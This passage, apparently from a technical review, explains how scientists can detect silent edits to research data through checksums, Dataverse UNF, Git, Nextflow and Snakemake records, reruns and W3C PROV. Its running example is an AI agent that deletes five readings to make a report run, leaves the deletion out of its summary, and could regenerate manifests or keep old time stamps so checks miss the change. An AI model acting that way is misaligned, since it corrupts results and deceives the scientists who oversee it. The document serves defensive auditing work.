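Comparing two trees also locates a difference quickly. If the agent changed one −40 to 40, the roots and only one of the two branches below them differ. Following the branch that differs at each level leads to the altered row in ten steps. This search works poorly after a deletion if rows are placed in the tree by their position in the file. If the agent deletes row 200, each later row moves up by one, and the comparison reports about 800 changes. Giving each row a fixed place based on its identifier avoids the problem.

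### False alarms, and hashes of values instead of bytes

A file's hash can change even when its data have not. Saving a table with Windows line endings changes the hash because it adds a byte to every row. Writing 20.10 as 20.1, moving a column or converting the file to another statistics program's format also changes it. Kunze and colleagues mention a checksum tool with a mode that converts line endings before hashing, so it can give different results for the same file on Windows and Unix. They also describe bags that fail because two operating systems encode an accented letter in a file name differently, so the check reports a file as missing when it is present.

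Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, compared checks on bytes with checks on content. Luo ran 20 analyses of a public breast cancer dataset, saved each as a package of files and made six damaged copies of each package, for instance with altered code or a changed result. Git, a program that stores versions of files, and a SHA-256 hash of the whole folder both rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted the 20 intact packages. Both checks used an intact reference from outside the package. Each damaged copy differed from its original by at least one byte, so this result was nearly guaranteed and does not estimate how many changes would go undetected in real laboratories. The more useful finding is that Git and the plain hash also flagged harmless rewrites that changed only a file's layout, while a hash that first put the content into a standard form accepted them.

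False alarms lead people to stop investigating mismatches. If the hash changes every time a colleague opens the table in a spreadsheet program and saves it, the scientist will soon assume that every mismatch is harmless, including the one caused by the agent's deletion.

The Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF) reduces the problem by hashing normalised values. It is a feature of Dataverse, open-source software that many universities use to run data repositories. The draft specification, Dataverse's *UNF Version 6*, gives the procedure:

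1. Round each number to seven significant digits and write it in a fixed notation, so that 20.1 and 20.10 both become +2.01e+1 and −40 becomes -4.e+1.
2. Cut each text value off after 128 characters, and write each missing value as three null bytes.
3. Join the values of a column in order, hash them with SHA-256 and keep the first 128 bits.
4. Sort the fingerprints of the columns and hash the sorted list to get one fingerprint for the table.

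According to Dataverse's *Universal Numerical Fingerprint (UNF)*, the same data stored in the statistics programs SPSS and Stata therefore have the same fingerprint. Sorting makes column order irrelevant, but row order still affects the fingerprint. The table below compares the UNF with an ordinary hash for a multi-column version of the example.

| What happens | Hash of the table file | UNF | Have the measurements changed? |
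|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the five rows | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| The agent turns −40 into 40 | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| A colleague saves the file with Windows line endings | Changes | Same | No |
| A colleague moves a column | Changes | Same | No |
| A colleague sorts the rows | Changes | Changes | No, unless their order has a meaning |
| The agent changes 20.000001 to 20.000002 | Changes | Same | Yes, slightly |
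| The agent renames a column | Changes | Same | No, but their meaning may have |
| The agent alters only the script | Same | Same | No |

For readings near 20, rounding hides changes smaller than about 0.00001, which hardly ever matter. Rounding is riskier for long numbers that differ only in their last digits. Patient numbers 1234567890 and 1234567899 both round to 1.234568 × 10⁹, so if a repository stores them as numbers, an agent could assign one patient's results to the other without changing the UNF. Astronomers often record times as a count of days that now exceeds 2.4 million. Seven digits cover only the whole days, so an observation's recorded time could change by several hours unnoticed. The specification allows more digits, but the Dataverse software never uses that option. Edits to a long comment after the 128th character also leave the UNF unchanged.

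The UNF calculation ignores column names, so relabelling a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the fingerprint. Keeping both the UNF and an MD5 checksum is safer. *How does UNF (and MD5) work in Dataverse?* (Durbin, 2019) explains that Dataverse gives every file an MD5 checksum by default and adds a UNF for each table it can read. If the checksum differs but the UNF does not, the likely causes are a new format, a new label or a very small change. If both differ, someone should check the values.

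### Keeping versions with Git, git-annex, DataLad and DVC

A checksum mismatch is of limited use if the old data are gone. Git, which programmers use to track changes to their code, stores each version of a file under its hash. Saving a version creates a "commit", a record containing the hash of the whole folder, the hash of the previous commit, an author, a date and a message. Each commit therefore depends on all the earlier ones, much as in a Merkle tree. If the scientist commits the table before the agent starts, Git can list the rows that differ afterwards and restore them.

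Git handles large data files badly, because every full copy of the repository includes every version. Three tools work around this:

- git-annex leaves only a small pointer in the repository, with the file's checksum in it, and keeps the contents elsewhere. It also tracks which disks or servers hold a copy.
- DataLad builds on Git and git-annex. It can nest one dataset inside another, and it can run a command and save that command with its input and output files as part of the commit.
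- DVC (Data Version Control) puts a short text file with the data's checksum into Git and stores the data in a separate cache or on a server.

With all of them, the history contains only what somebody commits. Many projects tell Git to ignore their data folder, so the deletion of five rows is not recorded. If an agent edits the table twice between commits, the history shows only the net result. The author's name is a setting on the computer, so an agent working in the scientist's account will normally commit under the scientist's name, with a message such as "fix report". An agent can also rewrite the history. That changes the hash of every later commit, but someone will notice only if they have a note of the old hash or a copy on a server that refuses rewritten histories.

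### Turning a mismatch into a readable list of changes

Git compares files line by line, which suits code better than data. Moving one column in a table changes every line. A data diff first parses the file according to its format, matches rows by an identifier, and then reports which rows and cells changed. *Binoc a field guide* (Library Innovation Lab, 2026) describes one such tool, from a group at the Harvard Law School Library. Binoc compares two snapshots of a dataset, including files inside zip archives, and writes a summary in plain words. For the table of readings, it would report something like "5 rows removed" and show some of them.

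The group tried Binoc on the list of variables for a large 2023 health survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It compared the web page saved by the Internet Archive in January 2025 with the current page. One variable had been added and six had been removed, including BIRTHSEX. Binoc automatically identified the variable name as the identifier for each row. However, its summary showed only three of the six deletions, and the rest were in a longer file meant for other programs. If five readings were deleted from a dataset, a scientist who read only the summary would learn the right number but might not see all the values.

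Diffs also show unimportant changes. When the group compared two copies of a dataset from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the summary mixed one important change, a column renamed from "Gender" to "Sex", with new download dates and altered text from the website's menus. Someone who knows the data still has to pick out what matters. That would be easier if the scientist compared only the data files, right after each agent session.

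### What makes a baseline trustworthy

All these comparisons need a baseline recorded before the agent had write access and stored where the agent cannot write. If the scientist first hashes the table after the agent has cleaned it, the hash covers only the 995 remaining rows and cannot reveal that others were removed. Archivists have the same problem with files that arrive without checksums. Orbis Cascade Alliance's *File Fixity & Data Integrity* recommends creating checksums at once and establishing trust "from this point forward". If several agents work on the data in turn, each session needs its own baseline, or nobody can tell which session caused a difference.

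A baseline stored next to the data is unreliable if an agent can change both. Kunze and colleagues designed BagIt's manifests to catch corruption, not deliberate attacks, and they recommend measures such as digital signatures for stronger protection. Luo points out that someone who controls both the data and the records can change the contents and recompute the hashes. An agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone. If the report script won't run because the table no longer matches its manifest, regenerating the manifest is an obvious way to clear the error, just as deleting the five rows was.

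An agent that runs in the scientist's account can usually write wherever the scientist can, including to the local Git repository. A folder that synchronises with a cloud service does not protect the data on its own, because it copies the deletion too. Safer places for the hash and the full copy are a data repository, a server account for which the agent has no password, or storage that does not allow overwriting. An email to a colleague containing the 64-character hash is enough to detect a change, but the scientist needs the full copy to see what changed or to recover the five readings.

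If the instrument legitimately adds readings to a table every day, the hash of the whole file changes every day, so a changed hash doesn't show whether earlier rows were altered. The scientist can instead hash the first 1,000 rows and check later that those rows still give the same hash.

A baseline records the data as they were, including any errors, such as the five faulty readings in the example's original table. Signed copies have the same limit. A digital signature, which Hardy's *Replication of government datasets and the principles of provenance* compares to the wax seal on an envelope, shows only that a copy has not changed since someone signed it.

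Hardy's group, the Library Innovation Lab, maintains a large baseline of this kind. Its *Announcing data.gov archive* (2025) reports that the lab had copied more than 311,000 datasets linked from data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. The lab began collecting in November 2024 and stores each dataset as a numbered BagIt package with SHA-256 manifests and signature files. Where the catalogue links only to a web page about a dataset, the archive does not contain the data itself.

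### Undocumented changes to US health datasets

In 2025, Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, compared federal health datasets with archived versions and found many changes, which they reported in *The Lancet*. Nothing suggests that AI agents made these changes, but users of the data faced the same problem as the scientist with the 995 rows.

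*Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown* (Galvin, 2025) describes a comparison that covered 232 datasets agencies had edited between late January and late March 2025, excluding those with regular updates. *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January* (Collins) reports that 114 of them, or 49%, were substantially altered. That is a share of the edited datasets, not of all federal health data. In 106 of the 114, the agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". Agencies acknowledged a change in only 15 and gave no notice in the other 99. Galvin reports that the fields meant for such notices were still empty in early May.

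*Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes how the two researchers compared archived versions from the Internet Archive with the current ones by hand, using the comparison function in Microsoft Word. They found changes to classifications, such as column headers, in 89 datasets and changes to descriptive text in about 25. The changes accelerated, with 4% made in late January and 72% in March. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the agency had used both words for the same data.

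Relabelling a column can mislead researchers even if every number stays the same, since people may answer a question about gender differently from one about sex. The UNF cannot detect this kind of change. An ordinary checksum of the data file would have changed, but it would not have shown whether the header or the figures had changed.

The researchers compared words and not numbers, so their study does not show whether anyone altered the figures. Binoc partly answers this for one dataset, a Department of Veterans Affairs table on veterans' use of health care in 2021. The Journalist's Resource reports that the table had not changed between its publication in 2022 and 5 March 2025. Using a copy from December 2024, the Library Innovation Lab confirmed that the department had renamed the column. The new name is the only change Binoc's summary lists for the data file itself, which suggests that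 the figures are intact.

US law does little to make such checks possible. Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) notes that the statute behind data.gov does not explicitly address whether agencies must keep versions of their data. Freilich and Kesselheim had to rely on copies that outsiders happened to have made. Many datasets had none, so they warn that their sample may not represent federal data as a whole. A checksum made today for a dataset with no old copy can reveal only future changes.

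## What workflow managers record and what rerunning an analysis shows

A baseline can show that five rows are missing, but not which action removed them. A workflow manager can identify the action if the change happened inside an analysis it ran. It runs each analysis as declared steps with named inputs and outputs, and saves details of each step. Anyone who has the steps can also rerun them on the original data to check whether they produce the reported numbers.

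### From a script to declared steps

Suppose the scientist splits the example script into two steps. The first reads the table and computes the mean. The second plots every reading on a logarithmic scale and prints the mean under the chart. A logarithmic scale can't show negative numbers, so on the full table the first step gives 19.7 and the second fails.

In Snakemake, a workflow manager popular in biology, each step is a "rule". As Snakemake's *Snakefiles and Rules* shows, a rule names its input files, its output files and the command that makes the outputs from the inputs. Here the "mean" rule would take readings.csv and produce mean.txt, and the "report" rule would take both files and produce report.html. Snakemake determines the order of the steps by starting from the file the scientist wants, finding the rule that makes it, and working backwards until it reaches files that already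 exist. Nextflow works forwards and starts each step when its inputs arrive.

Galaxy is a web platform where users pick tools from a menu and can save a series of them as a workflow. The Common Workflow Language (CWL) is a shared format for describing workflow steps. Several programs can run CWL workflows, and what is recorded depends partly on which one is used. The table shows what each system typically records. In the software column, a container is a packaged copy of the programs a step needs, and Conda is a tool that installs specified versions of programs.

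| System | Inputs | Code | Parameters | Software | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakemake | File names, with checksums for small files | The rule's command or script | Values given to the rule | Conda environment or container | File names and running times |
| Nextflow, with data lineage on | Links to earlier outputs, or paths with checksums | The step's script, plus the repository and commit | Values set for the run | Conda environment or container | Path, size, times and checksum |
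| Galaxy | The datasets the tool read | Tool name and version | The tool's settings | Tool version and dependencies | A new dataset, with the old one left in place |
| CWL, run with cwltool | Paths, with optional checksums | A description of the command | Values in an input file | Container or package list, if the author declares one | Path, size and SHA-1 checksum |

Several workflow managers can export these details in a common format, Workflow Run RO-Crate. None of the four requires a reason for altering data.

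### When a step runs again

Workflow managers avoid repeating work, so they need a rule for deciding whether a step is out of date. Seqera's *Caching and resuming*, from the company that develops Nextflow, describes the procedure for a resumed run:

1. Before running a step, Nextflow computes a hash from details such as its script, its software and its inputs.
2. It looks for the same hash among the steps it has run before.
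3. If it finds one, it checks that the earlier run ended properly and that its output files are still there.
4. If they are, it reuses those files. Otherwise it runs the step.

By default, Nextflow's hash covers each input file's path, size and time of last modification, but not its contents. Seqera's *cache* lists two alternatives, a "lenient" mode that ignores the time and a "deep" mode that reads the contents. The table below compares the three modes on readings.csv after an earlier run has computed the mean.

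| What happens to readings.csv | Lenient | Default | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the five rows, and the file shrinks from 6,000 to 5,970 bytes | Runs again | Runs again | Runs again |
| The agent overwrites each -40.0 with 20.00 | Reuses 19.7 | Runs again | Runs again |
| The agent does the same and restores the old time stamp | Reuses 19.7 | Reuses 19.7 | Runs again |
| A colleague restores an identical copy with a new time stamp | Reuses 19.7 | Runs again | Reuses 19.7 |

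A missed edit can produce a report that contradicts itself. In lenient mode, after the agent has overwritten the five values, Nextflow reuses the old mean but has to run the report step because it failed last time. The report then prints 19.7 under a chart in which every reading is close to 20. An agent that edits a copy of a file can easily carry over the old time stamp without meaning to conceal the change, because ordinary copying commands have an option that preserves time stamps.

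Lenient mode exists because some shared file systems report inconsistent timestamps, which makes steps rerun unnecessarily. Some users cannot avoid it. AWS states that HealthOmics, its cloud service for biological data, uses lenient mode and does not support deep mode. Where deep mode is available, it has to read every input in full, which takes about 33 minutes per terabyte at 500 megabytes a second.

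Snakemake uses time stamps to detect changes to data and stored details to detect other changes. By default, it reruns a rule after a change to the code, the set of input files, modification times, parameters or the software environment (I2BC, *Getting started with Snakemake*). The time test checks whether an input is newer than the output made from it (hhemt, *When and why re-runs happen*). Snakemake uses its checksums of small files only when a time stamp has changed, to avoid a needless rerun, so they miss an edit that keeps the old time stamp. Before version 7.8.0, Snakemake tested only time stamps, so an agent that changed a filter's threshold from −50 to 0 would not have triggered a rerun.

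The newer tests have gaps too. According to Snakemake's notes for version 9.1.5, parameters that a function derives from the input or output do not count as triggers for a rerun. Users can also switch tests off. In a bug report on Snakemake 7.25, a user complains that reformatting a script makes its steps run again, and that the only workaround is an option that reverts to time stamps alone. An agent could choose the same option merely to avoid an unnecessary six-hour rerun, and Snakemake would then not detect later changes to parameters.

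Even when the test works, the workflow manager gives no warning. It treats the altered table as new data, computes 20.0 and reports that the run succeeded. The only sign of the change is that a step the scientist expected to be up to date has run again.

### Nextflow's data lineage

Nextflow can also keep a longer record. Seqera's *Getting started with data lineage* describes an experimental feature, added in version 25.04, that users have to switch on. The feature writes a record for each run, each successful step and each output file, and links them. Starting from report.html, the scientist can follow the links to the step that made it, then to mean.txt, then to the step that computed the mean and the table it read.

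A command compares the records of two steps. In Seqera's demonstration, someone adds the comment "# hello!" to a script, and the command marks the changed line. It would mark an added line that skips negative readings just as clearly, but only if someone runs the command.

The records leave out failed steps because a step that never finished has no outputs to describe. In the example, the crash on the five readings led the agent to change the table, but the lineage would contain only the later step that succeeded on 995 rows.

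The default checksums also can't show whether two files have the same contents, because they are computed from each file's path and attributes. In Seqera's own example, a report of 5,079,806 bytes has one checksum in the folder where the step ran and a different one in the results folder. This matters for the design proposal in Miller (2026), in *ADR*, for a command that would count two runs as equivalent if the same code and parameters produced the same published files. A Nextflow developer who reviewed the proposal notes that the test needs deep mode, which computes checksums from file contents, because otherwise identical data in two places will look different. A laboratory that wants to use lineage records as a baseline should therefore use deep mode or keep its own SHA-256 hashes.

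By default, the records go into a folder inside the working directory, where an agent with a shell can alter or delete them. Seqera's commercial platform keeps them in separate cloud storage, and Seqera's *Data lineage* calls the result "immutable". However, the platform's set-up instructions give the machines that run the analysis permission to write to that storage, so a step in the analysis could in principle replace a record unless the laboratory also blocks overwriting. The platform also records which user launched a run, but an agent working in the scientist's account appears under the scientist's name, as it does in Git commits.

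### The same deletion inside and outside the workflow

In one version of the example, the agent adds a step called "drop_faulty" between the table and the mean. The step reads readings.csv, removes every reading below a limit of 0 and writes the rest to clean.csv, leaving the original table unchanged. The workflow manager saves the script, the limit, the 1,000-row input and the 995-row output. The change is silent if the agent's summary doesn't mention it, but the scientist can easily find it by reading the list of steps and undo it by removing the step.

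In the other version, the agent opens readings.csv in an editor, deletes the five rows, saves the file and resumes the workflow. No workflow step deleted the rows, so no step's record contains the deletion. Nextflow detects the new size and time stamp and computes the mean again. If lineage was on for both runs, the records hold two checksums for the same path, which shows only that the input changed. If the agent edits the table before the first run, the records don't show even that change.

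The record can even be wrong. Suppose readings.csv is the output of an earlier step that converts the instrument's files, and the agent edits it after that step has finished. When Nextflow resumes, it checks only that the converter finished properly and that its output exists, so it accepts the edited table as the converter's work. Snakemake also accepts it, because the edited table is newer than the instrument's files and so looks up to date. Anyone who follows the links back from the report will conclude that the converter produced 995 rows. An older lineage record would still give the file's size as 6,000 bytes, but the resume check does not use that record.

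An agent can also change the workflow itself. If it adds the filter to the existing "mean" step, the list of steps stays the same, and someone can find the new line only by comparing the scripts. Git makes that comparison easy if the scientist committed the workflow before the agent started. The comparison is harder after a long session in which the agent has rewritten most of the steps, because the filter is then one edit among hundreds of legitimate ones. The agent may also bypass the workflow, compute the mean in its own code and paste the result into the report, in which case the workflow manager has no record of the calculation.

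### When the agent chooses the steps

All of this assumes that somebody declared the steps in advance. An agent cleaning a dataset often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no plan to compare the deletion against.

In the review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) ranks workflows by how much a model controls them. At the low end, the model is one fixed step, such as an image classifier. Higher up, its output determines which of several prepared branches to take, then creates, cancels or changes steps during the run. At the top, the workflow also uses its results to retrain the model. An agent told to get a report to run ranks well above the fixed step because it can write steps that nobody prepared.

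Alnasir points out that recording that step B followed step A does not explain why the workflow took B instead of C. The record must also include the model and its exact version, the model's input, the rule that turned its output into a decision, the action that followed, and any estimate of confidence. For the five readings, it would contain the error message, the rows the agent read, the rule "drop readings below zero" and the deletion. Alnasir also asks that records separate the steps an agent proposed from those it carried out. An agent might plan to flag the faulty readings but delete them instead, so a record of the plan alone would mislead. These requirements come from reasoning about published systems, and the review did not test whether they help anyone find errors.

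Nextflow now covers part of this list. Seqera's *Agents* describes a preview feature, added in version 26.10, that runs an agent as a step in a workflow. The lineage record includes the model's name, the instructions, the prompt template, the permitted tools and the inputs. Nextflow saves the agent's result as it does for any other step. In Seqera's example, the field for the exact model version is empty, and the record has no field for the commands the agent ran. Users can turn on a separate trace of the agent's execution.

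Whether a deletion shows up in the record therefore depends on which tools the agent has. If the agent may only call steps that the scientist has declared, Nextflow runs each call as a separate step with its own record, and a deletion by "drop_faulty" becomes visible again. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the agent can write only to its own working folder, which protects the original table. The other offers a shell, and Nextflow's *nf-agent-pi* (2026) warns that shell commands have no boundary inside the container. One shell command could drop the five rows and leave only its output in the lineage.

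Restricting an agent to declared tools limits what it can do with an unfamiliar problem. A less restrictive option is to write down which changes it may make on its own. Alnasir proposes something similar for benchmarks, a "control contract" that sets out which events may alter a run and what counts as a useful outcome. For the table, such a contract could allow the agent to mark readings as suspect but require the scientist's approval to exclude them. A program could then look for unapproved exclusions as breaches of the contract, even though nobody had planned the agent's steps.

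### Rerunning from untouched inputs

Rerunning an analysis can expose edits that left no record. The scientist restores the original table, confirms its checksum, and runs the final version of the workflow in an empty folder with no saved results, because a resumed run would reuse the files being checked. When an agent runs as a step in Nextflow, resuming reuses its stored answer, which will always match the earlier run.

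If the new output matches the reported one, the declared steps are enough to produce the result from the original data. A hand edit that affected the number would have caused a mismatch. The table shows how this applies to five ways of getting the report to run.

| What the agent did | Mean in the report | Rerun on the original table | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the five rows by hand | 20.0 | Computes 19.7, then fails at the chart | Yes |
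| Changed −40 to 40 by hand | 20.1 | Computes 19.7, then fails at the chart | Yes |
| Repaired the chart and typed 20.0 over the mean | 20.0 | 19.7 | Yes |
| Made the script skip negative values | 20.0 | 20.0 | No |
| Added a declared step that deletes the rows | 20.0 | 20.0 | No |

A mismatch can occur even when nothing is wrong. Many analyses use random numbers, for example to draw a sample, and give slightly different results unless they start from the same seed, the number that fixes the random sequence. Hardware also matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Containers do not prevent these differences. Alnasir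 notes that a container image fixes the software but not the seed, the parameters, the model's weights or the hardware.

The comparison therefore needs a tolerance. One way to set it is to run the unchanged analysis several times, measure how much the results vary, and choose a limit above that variation but below the smallest difference that would matter. For a mean of 1,000 readings, rounding affects only digits far beyond the sixth decimal place, so a tolerance of 0.000001 allows for rounding but still detects a shift of 0.3.

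Random sampling makes the same shift much harder to detect. If the analysis averages 500 readings drawn at random from the 1,000, each faulty reading in the sample lowers the average by 0.12. Two runs without the agent's change but with different seeds typically differ by about 0.2, so the agent's shift of 0.3 would fall within a tolerance of twice that, 0.4. If the original seed was saved, the rerun can draw the same 500 rows that a first run without the change would have drawn, and the tolerance can go back to almost zero.

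Agent developers often release code without the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems that others could run, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with seeds or execution traces. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that outsiders can often run such a system without being able to check what it did in a particular run.

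Calls to language models cause larger differences. The same prompt can produce different text, and the provider may change which model a name refers to. Running the agent again is a poor test because a second agent might repair the chart and leave the table alone, which would not show what the first one did. Rerunning the code that the agent left behind is a better test. If that code calls a model, the scientist can use the model's saved replies and test every other step.

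Alnasir suggests stating which level of reproducibility an analysis aims for: an exact replay, the same decisions, statistically equivalent results, or a reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision. An exact replay should be possible for the plain mean, but reconstructing the evidence may be the only realistic goal for the agent's choice to delete five rows.

A full rerun takes about as much computing as the original run, so the table of readings takes seconds but a week-long simulation takes another week. The laboratory also pays again for any model calls. It can save money by rerunning only some steps and comparing each output with the file that the next step read. Rerunning 10 steps out of 100 at random has only a 10% chance of including the one whose output the agent edited, so it makes more sense to choose steps whose files changed during the agent's session. The laboratory also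 has to keep the original inputs and the old software, and storing them may cost more than the computing if the datasets are large.

Rerunning the edited workflow cannot expose a bad deletion that the agent wrote into the code, because the rerun repeats the deletion. This is why the last two rows of the table match perfectly, and they would match on any machine and with any tolerance. The scientist can learn more by also running the version from before the agent's session, which computes 19.7 on the original data table and fails at the chart. Both runs use the same data, so the difference must come from the code, and the scientist can find the line that drops the readings by comparing the two versions.

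## How W3C PROV and RO-Crate describe where data came from

Several programs often handle the same table. For example, an instrument's software writes the readings, an agent edits them from a shell, and a workflow manager computes the mean. Each program keeps records in its own format, so tracing the table's history across them requires a common way to describe what happened. PROV, W3C's family of provenance standards, supplies the vocabulary for this description. RO-Crate, a packaging format for research data, puts the description in the same folder as the files.

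### Entities, activities and PROV agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three classes. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. A PROV agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent's actions.

In PROV, some aspects of an entity are fixed, so a thing that changes in those aspects becomes a new entity. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge is described as two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, the table with 1,000 rows and the table with 995 rows are two entities, even if both are named readings.csv.

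Six relations do most of the work.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to use the entity |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity, which did not exist before |
| wasDerivedFrom(new, old) | The old entity influenced the new one, for instance as its earlier version |
| wasAssociatedWith(activity, PROV agent) | The PROV agent had a role in the activity |
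| wasAttributedTo(entity, PROV agent) | The PROV agent bears responsibility for the entity |
| actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, principal) | The delegate acted for the principal, who keeps some responsibility |

Derivation is the hardest of these relations to establish. If a painter mixes a paint but never uses it on the canvas, W3C would not normally consider the painting to be derived from that paint. Similarly, if a script opens both the table and a settings file before it writes the mean, the first two relations do not show which file affected the number. The standard does not specify how to determine that a derivation took place.

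### The deletion as a graph

W3C also defines a notation for human readers, PROV-N, in which each statement is a relation followed by its parts in brackets. With simplified syntax and invented, shortened hashes, a record of the example could look like this:

```
entity(table_v1, [rows=1000, sha256="3f9a"])
entity(table_v2, [rows=995, sha256="b71c"])
entity(script, [sha256="08de"])
entity(report, [mean=20.0])

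activity(measure)
activity(delete_rows)
activity(make_report)

agent(scientist, [type="Person"])
agent(ai_agent, [type="SoftwareAgent"])
actedOnBehalfOf(ai_agent, scientist)

wasGeneratedBy(table_v1, measure)
wasAssociatedWith(measure, scientist)

used(delete_rows, table_v1)
wasGeneratedBy(table_v2, delete_rows)
wasDerivedFrom(table_v2, table_v1)
wasAssociatedWith(delete_rows, ai_agent)
wasAttributedTo(table_v2, ai_agent)

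used(make_report, table_v2)
used(make_report, script)
wasGeneratedBy(report, make_report)
wasDerivedFrom(report, table_v2)
wasAssociatedWith(make_report, ai_agent)
```

A reader who works backwards from the report reaches the 995-row table, then the deletion and the agent that carried it out, and finally the 1,000-row table. The scientist would learn that five rows disappeared between the two versions, but not why. The record could partly explain why by including the crash as another activity, which used table_v1 and generated an error message that the deletion then used. PROV can describe failed steps, which Nextflow's lineage leaves out. An association can also name a plan, so the record could include the scientist's request, and a reader could compare it with what the agent did.

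PROV does not require row counts or hashes, but an application can record them as attributes. Hashes are worth including because without them nothing links the name "table_v2" to a particular file on disk.

### Queries that expose a silent change

A program can search such a graph for gaps and for steps that the agent did not mention. The table lists four queries and the kind of change each would find.

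| Question | Pattern to search for | What a hit could mean in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the present file in the record? | The file's hash matches no recorded entity | The agent deleted the rows after the last recorded activity |
| Did a listed activity make every version that was used? | used(a, e) with no wasGeneratedBy(e, …) | The report script read a 995-row table that no listed activity made |
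| Does the result go back to the original data? | No chain of derivations from report to table_v1 | The agent typed in the mean or took it from other data |
| Which changes did the agent leave out of its summary? | Activities of ai_agent that generated a new table, minus those in the summary | The agent deleted the rows and did not say so |

The second query is the most useful when an agent edits the table by hand and the recording software covers only the report script. It also returns raw files, because many instruments write no PROV statements. The laboratory therefore has to keep a baseline list of the raw inputs it accepts, with their hashes.

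This query fails if the software identifies files by path alone. Both versions of the table are then recorded as a single entity, readings.csv, with the measurement as its origin, so the deletion leaves no gap in the record. If the agent instead made the script skip negative values, queries on the table would find nothing wrong, but the first two queries would work in the same way on the script's hash. Agents write their summaries in ordinary prose, so the fourth query needs a person or another model to match the steps to the summary.

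### What PROV-CONSTRAINTS can check

De Nies (2013), in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, sets out the rules that make a PROV record consistent. This companion standard, PROV-CONSTRAINTS, has four kinds of rule:

- Uniqueness rules require statements about the same thing to agree. The deletion cannot have two different start times.
- Ordering rules require a possible sequence of events. No activity can use table_v2 before it exists.
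- Type rules require each part of a statement to belong to the right class. Only an activity can use something.
- Impossibility rules forbid certain patterns. Nothing can be both an entity and an activity.

To check the order of events, a program draws an arrow from each event to those that must follow it and looks for loops. If a record lists table_v2 as derived from table_v1 and table_v1 as derived from table_v2, each table would have to be older than the other, so the record is invalid. Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides designed ProvValidator, an online service that runs these checks.

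A record can pass validation and still contain obvious contradictions. The ordering rules don't use clock times, because different computers' clocks may disagree, so a record that dates the deletion an hour before the measurement can be valid. Software may flag the times as suspicious, but the standard does not require it. There is also no rule limiting an entity to one row count, so if one statement gives table_v1 1,000 rows and another gives it 995, the validator merges them and keeps both values.

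PROV can also describe where a record came from. A bundle is a named set of statements that counts as an entity, so another statement can attribute it to whoever wrote it. One bundle could hold the agent's account of a session, and another could hold the log from a program outside the agent that monitored the files. PROV's rules apply to each bundle separately, so both are valid even if the agent's account leaves out the deletion.

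Missing statements do not make a record invalid either. If a record mentions table_v2 but not how it arose, the rules allow a program to infer that some unnamed activity generated it. The record above would therefore still be valid without its statements about the deletion. This makes sense for a standard that combines records from many sources, none of which covers everything, but it means that a record with no deletion in it is not evidence that nobody deleted anything. The search for versions of unknown origin therefore depends on an assumption from outside PROV, that the software should have recorded every change to the folder. A gap in the record is a reason to investigate only if that assumption holds.

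### How RO-Crate describes a folder of files

*RO-Crate Metadata Specification 1.2* (Sefton, Ó Carragáin and colleagues, 2025) defines the current form of a crate, a folder of research files with a description in a file called ro-crate-metadata.json. The description uses JSON-LD, a version of the JSON text format that links each term to a published definition, so that different programs interpret a term such as "author" the same way. Most terms come from Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines support.

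The metadata file contains a flat list of entries, each with an identifier that other entries can refer to. One entry identifies the file as RO-Crate metadata and points to a second, which describes the folder as a whole. Further entries can describe data, code, people, organisations and equipment. For a version of the example in which the agent saves its result as a new file, part of the list could read:

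```
{"@id": "readings.csv", "@type": "File"},
{"@id": "clean.csv", "@type": "File"},
{"@id": "drop_faulty.py", "@type": ["File", "SoftwareSourceCode"]},
{"@id": "#scientist", "@type": "Person"},
{"@id": "#deletion", "@type": "CreateAction",
  "agent": {"@id": "#scientist"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "drop_faulty.py"},
  "object": {"@id": "readings.csv"},
  "result": {"@id": "clean.csv"}}
```

A "CreateAction" corresponds to a PROV activity, its "object" to what the activity used and its "result" to what the activity generated. The "agent" here is the scientist because the expected type for that field in Schema.org is a person or an organisation. The crate can describe the AI agent as software, but a further entry or note is needed to show that the AI agent, not the scientist, decided to delete the rows.

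A crate identifies a local file by its path within the folder. If the agent deletes the rows from readings.csv in place, the entry for that step lists the same file as both input and output. Saving the result under a new name avoids this problem. RO-Crate also doesn't require the metadata to describe every file, so an undescribed file is not a reason for suspicion. BagIt requires its manifest to list all the data files, and a laboratory can put a crate inside a bag to get both the crate's descriptions and a complete file list.

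A profile adds rules to RO-Crate for a particular purpose. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2024) presents Workflow Run RO-Crate, which has three profiles for describing computations.

| Profile | What it describes | What it would contain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Process Run Crate | Runs of one or more tools, with no workflow declared beforehand | The deletion script and then the report script |
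| Workflow Run Crate | A run of a declared workflow as a whole | The workflow, the table that went in and the report that came out |
| Provenance Run Crate | The same run, with each step and intermediate file | Also the "drop_faulty" step and clean.csv |

*Process Run Crate* covers an "implicit workflow", in which the tools were run by hand or by a script, so it suits an agent that works without a declared plan. *Workflow Run Crate* does not require a separate entry for each step, so a reader would have to find a deletion in the workflow's code. *Provenance Run Crate* requires entries for the tools that the workflow ran.

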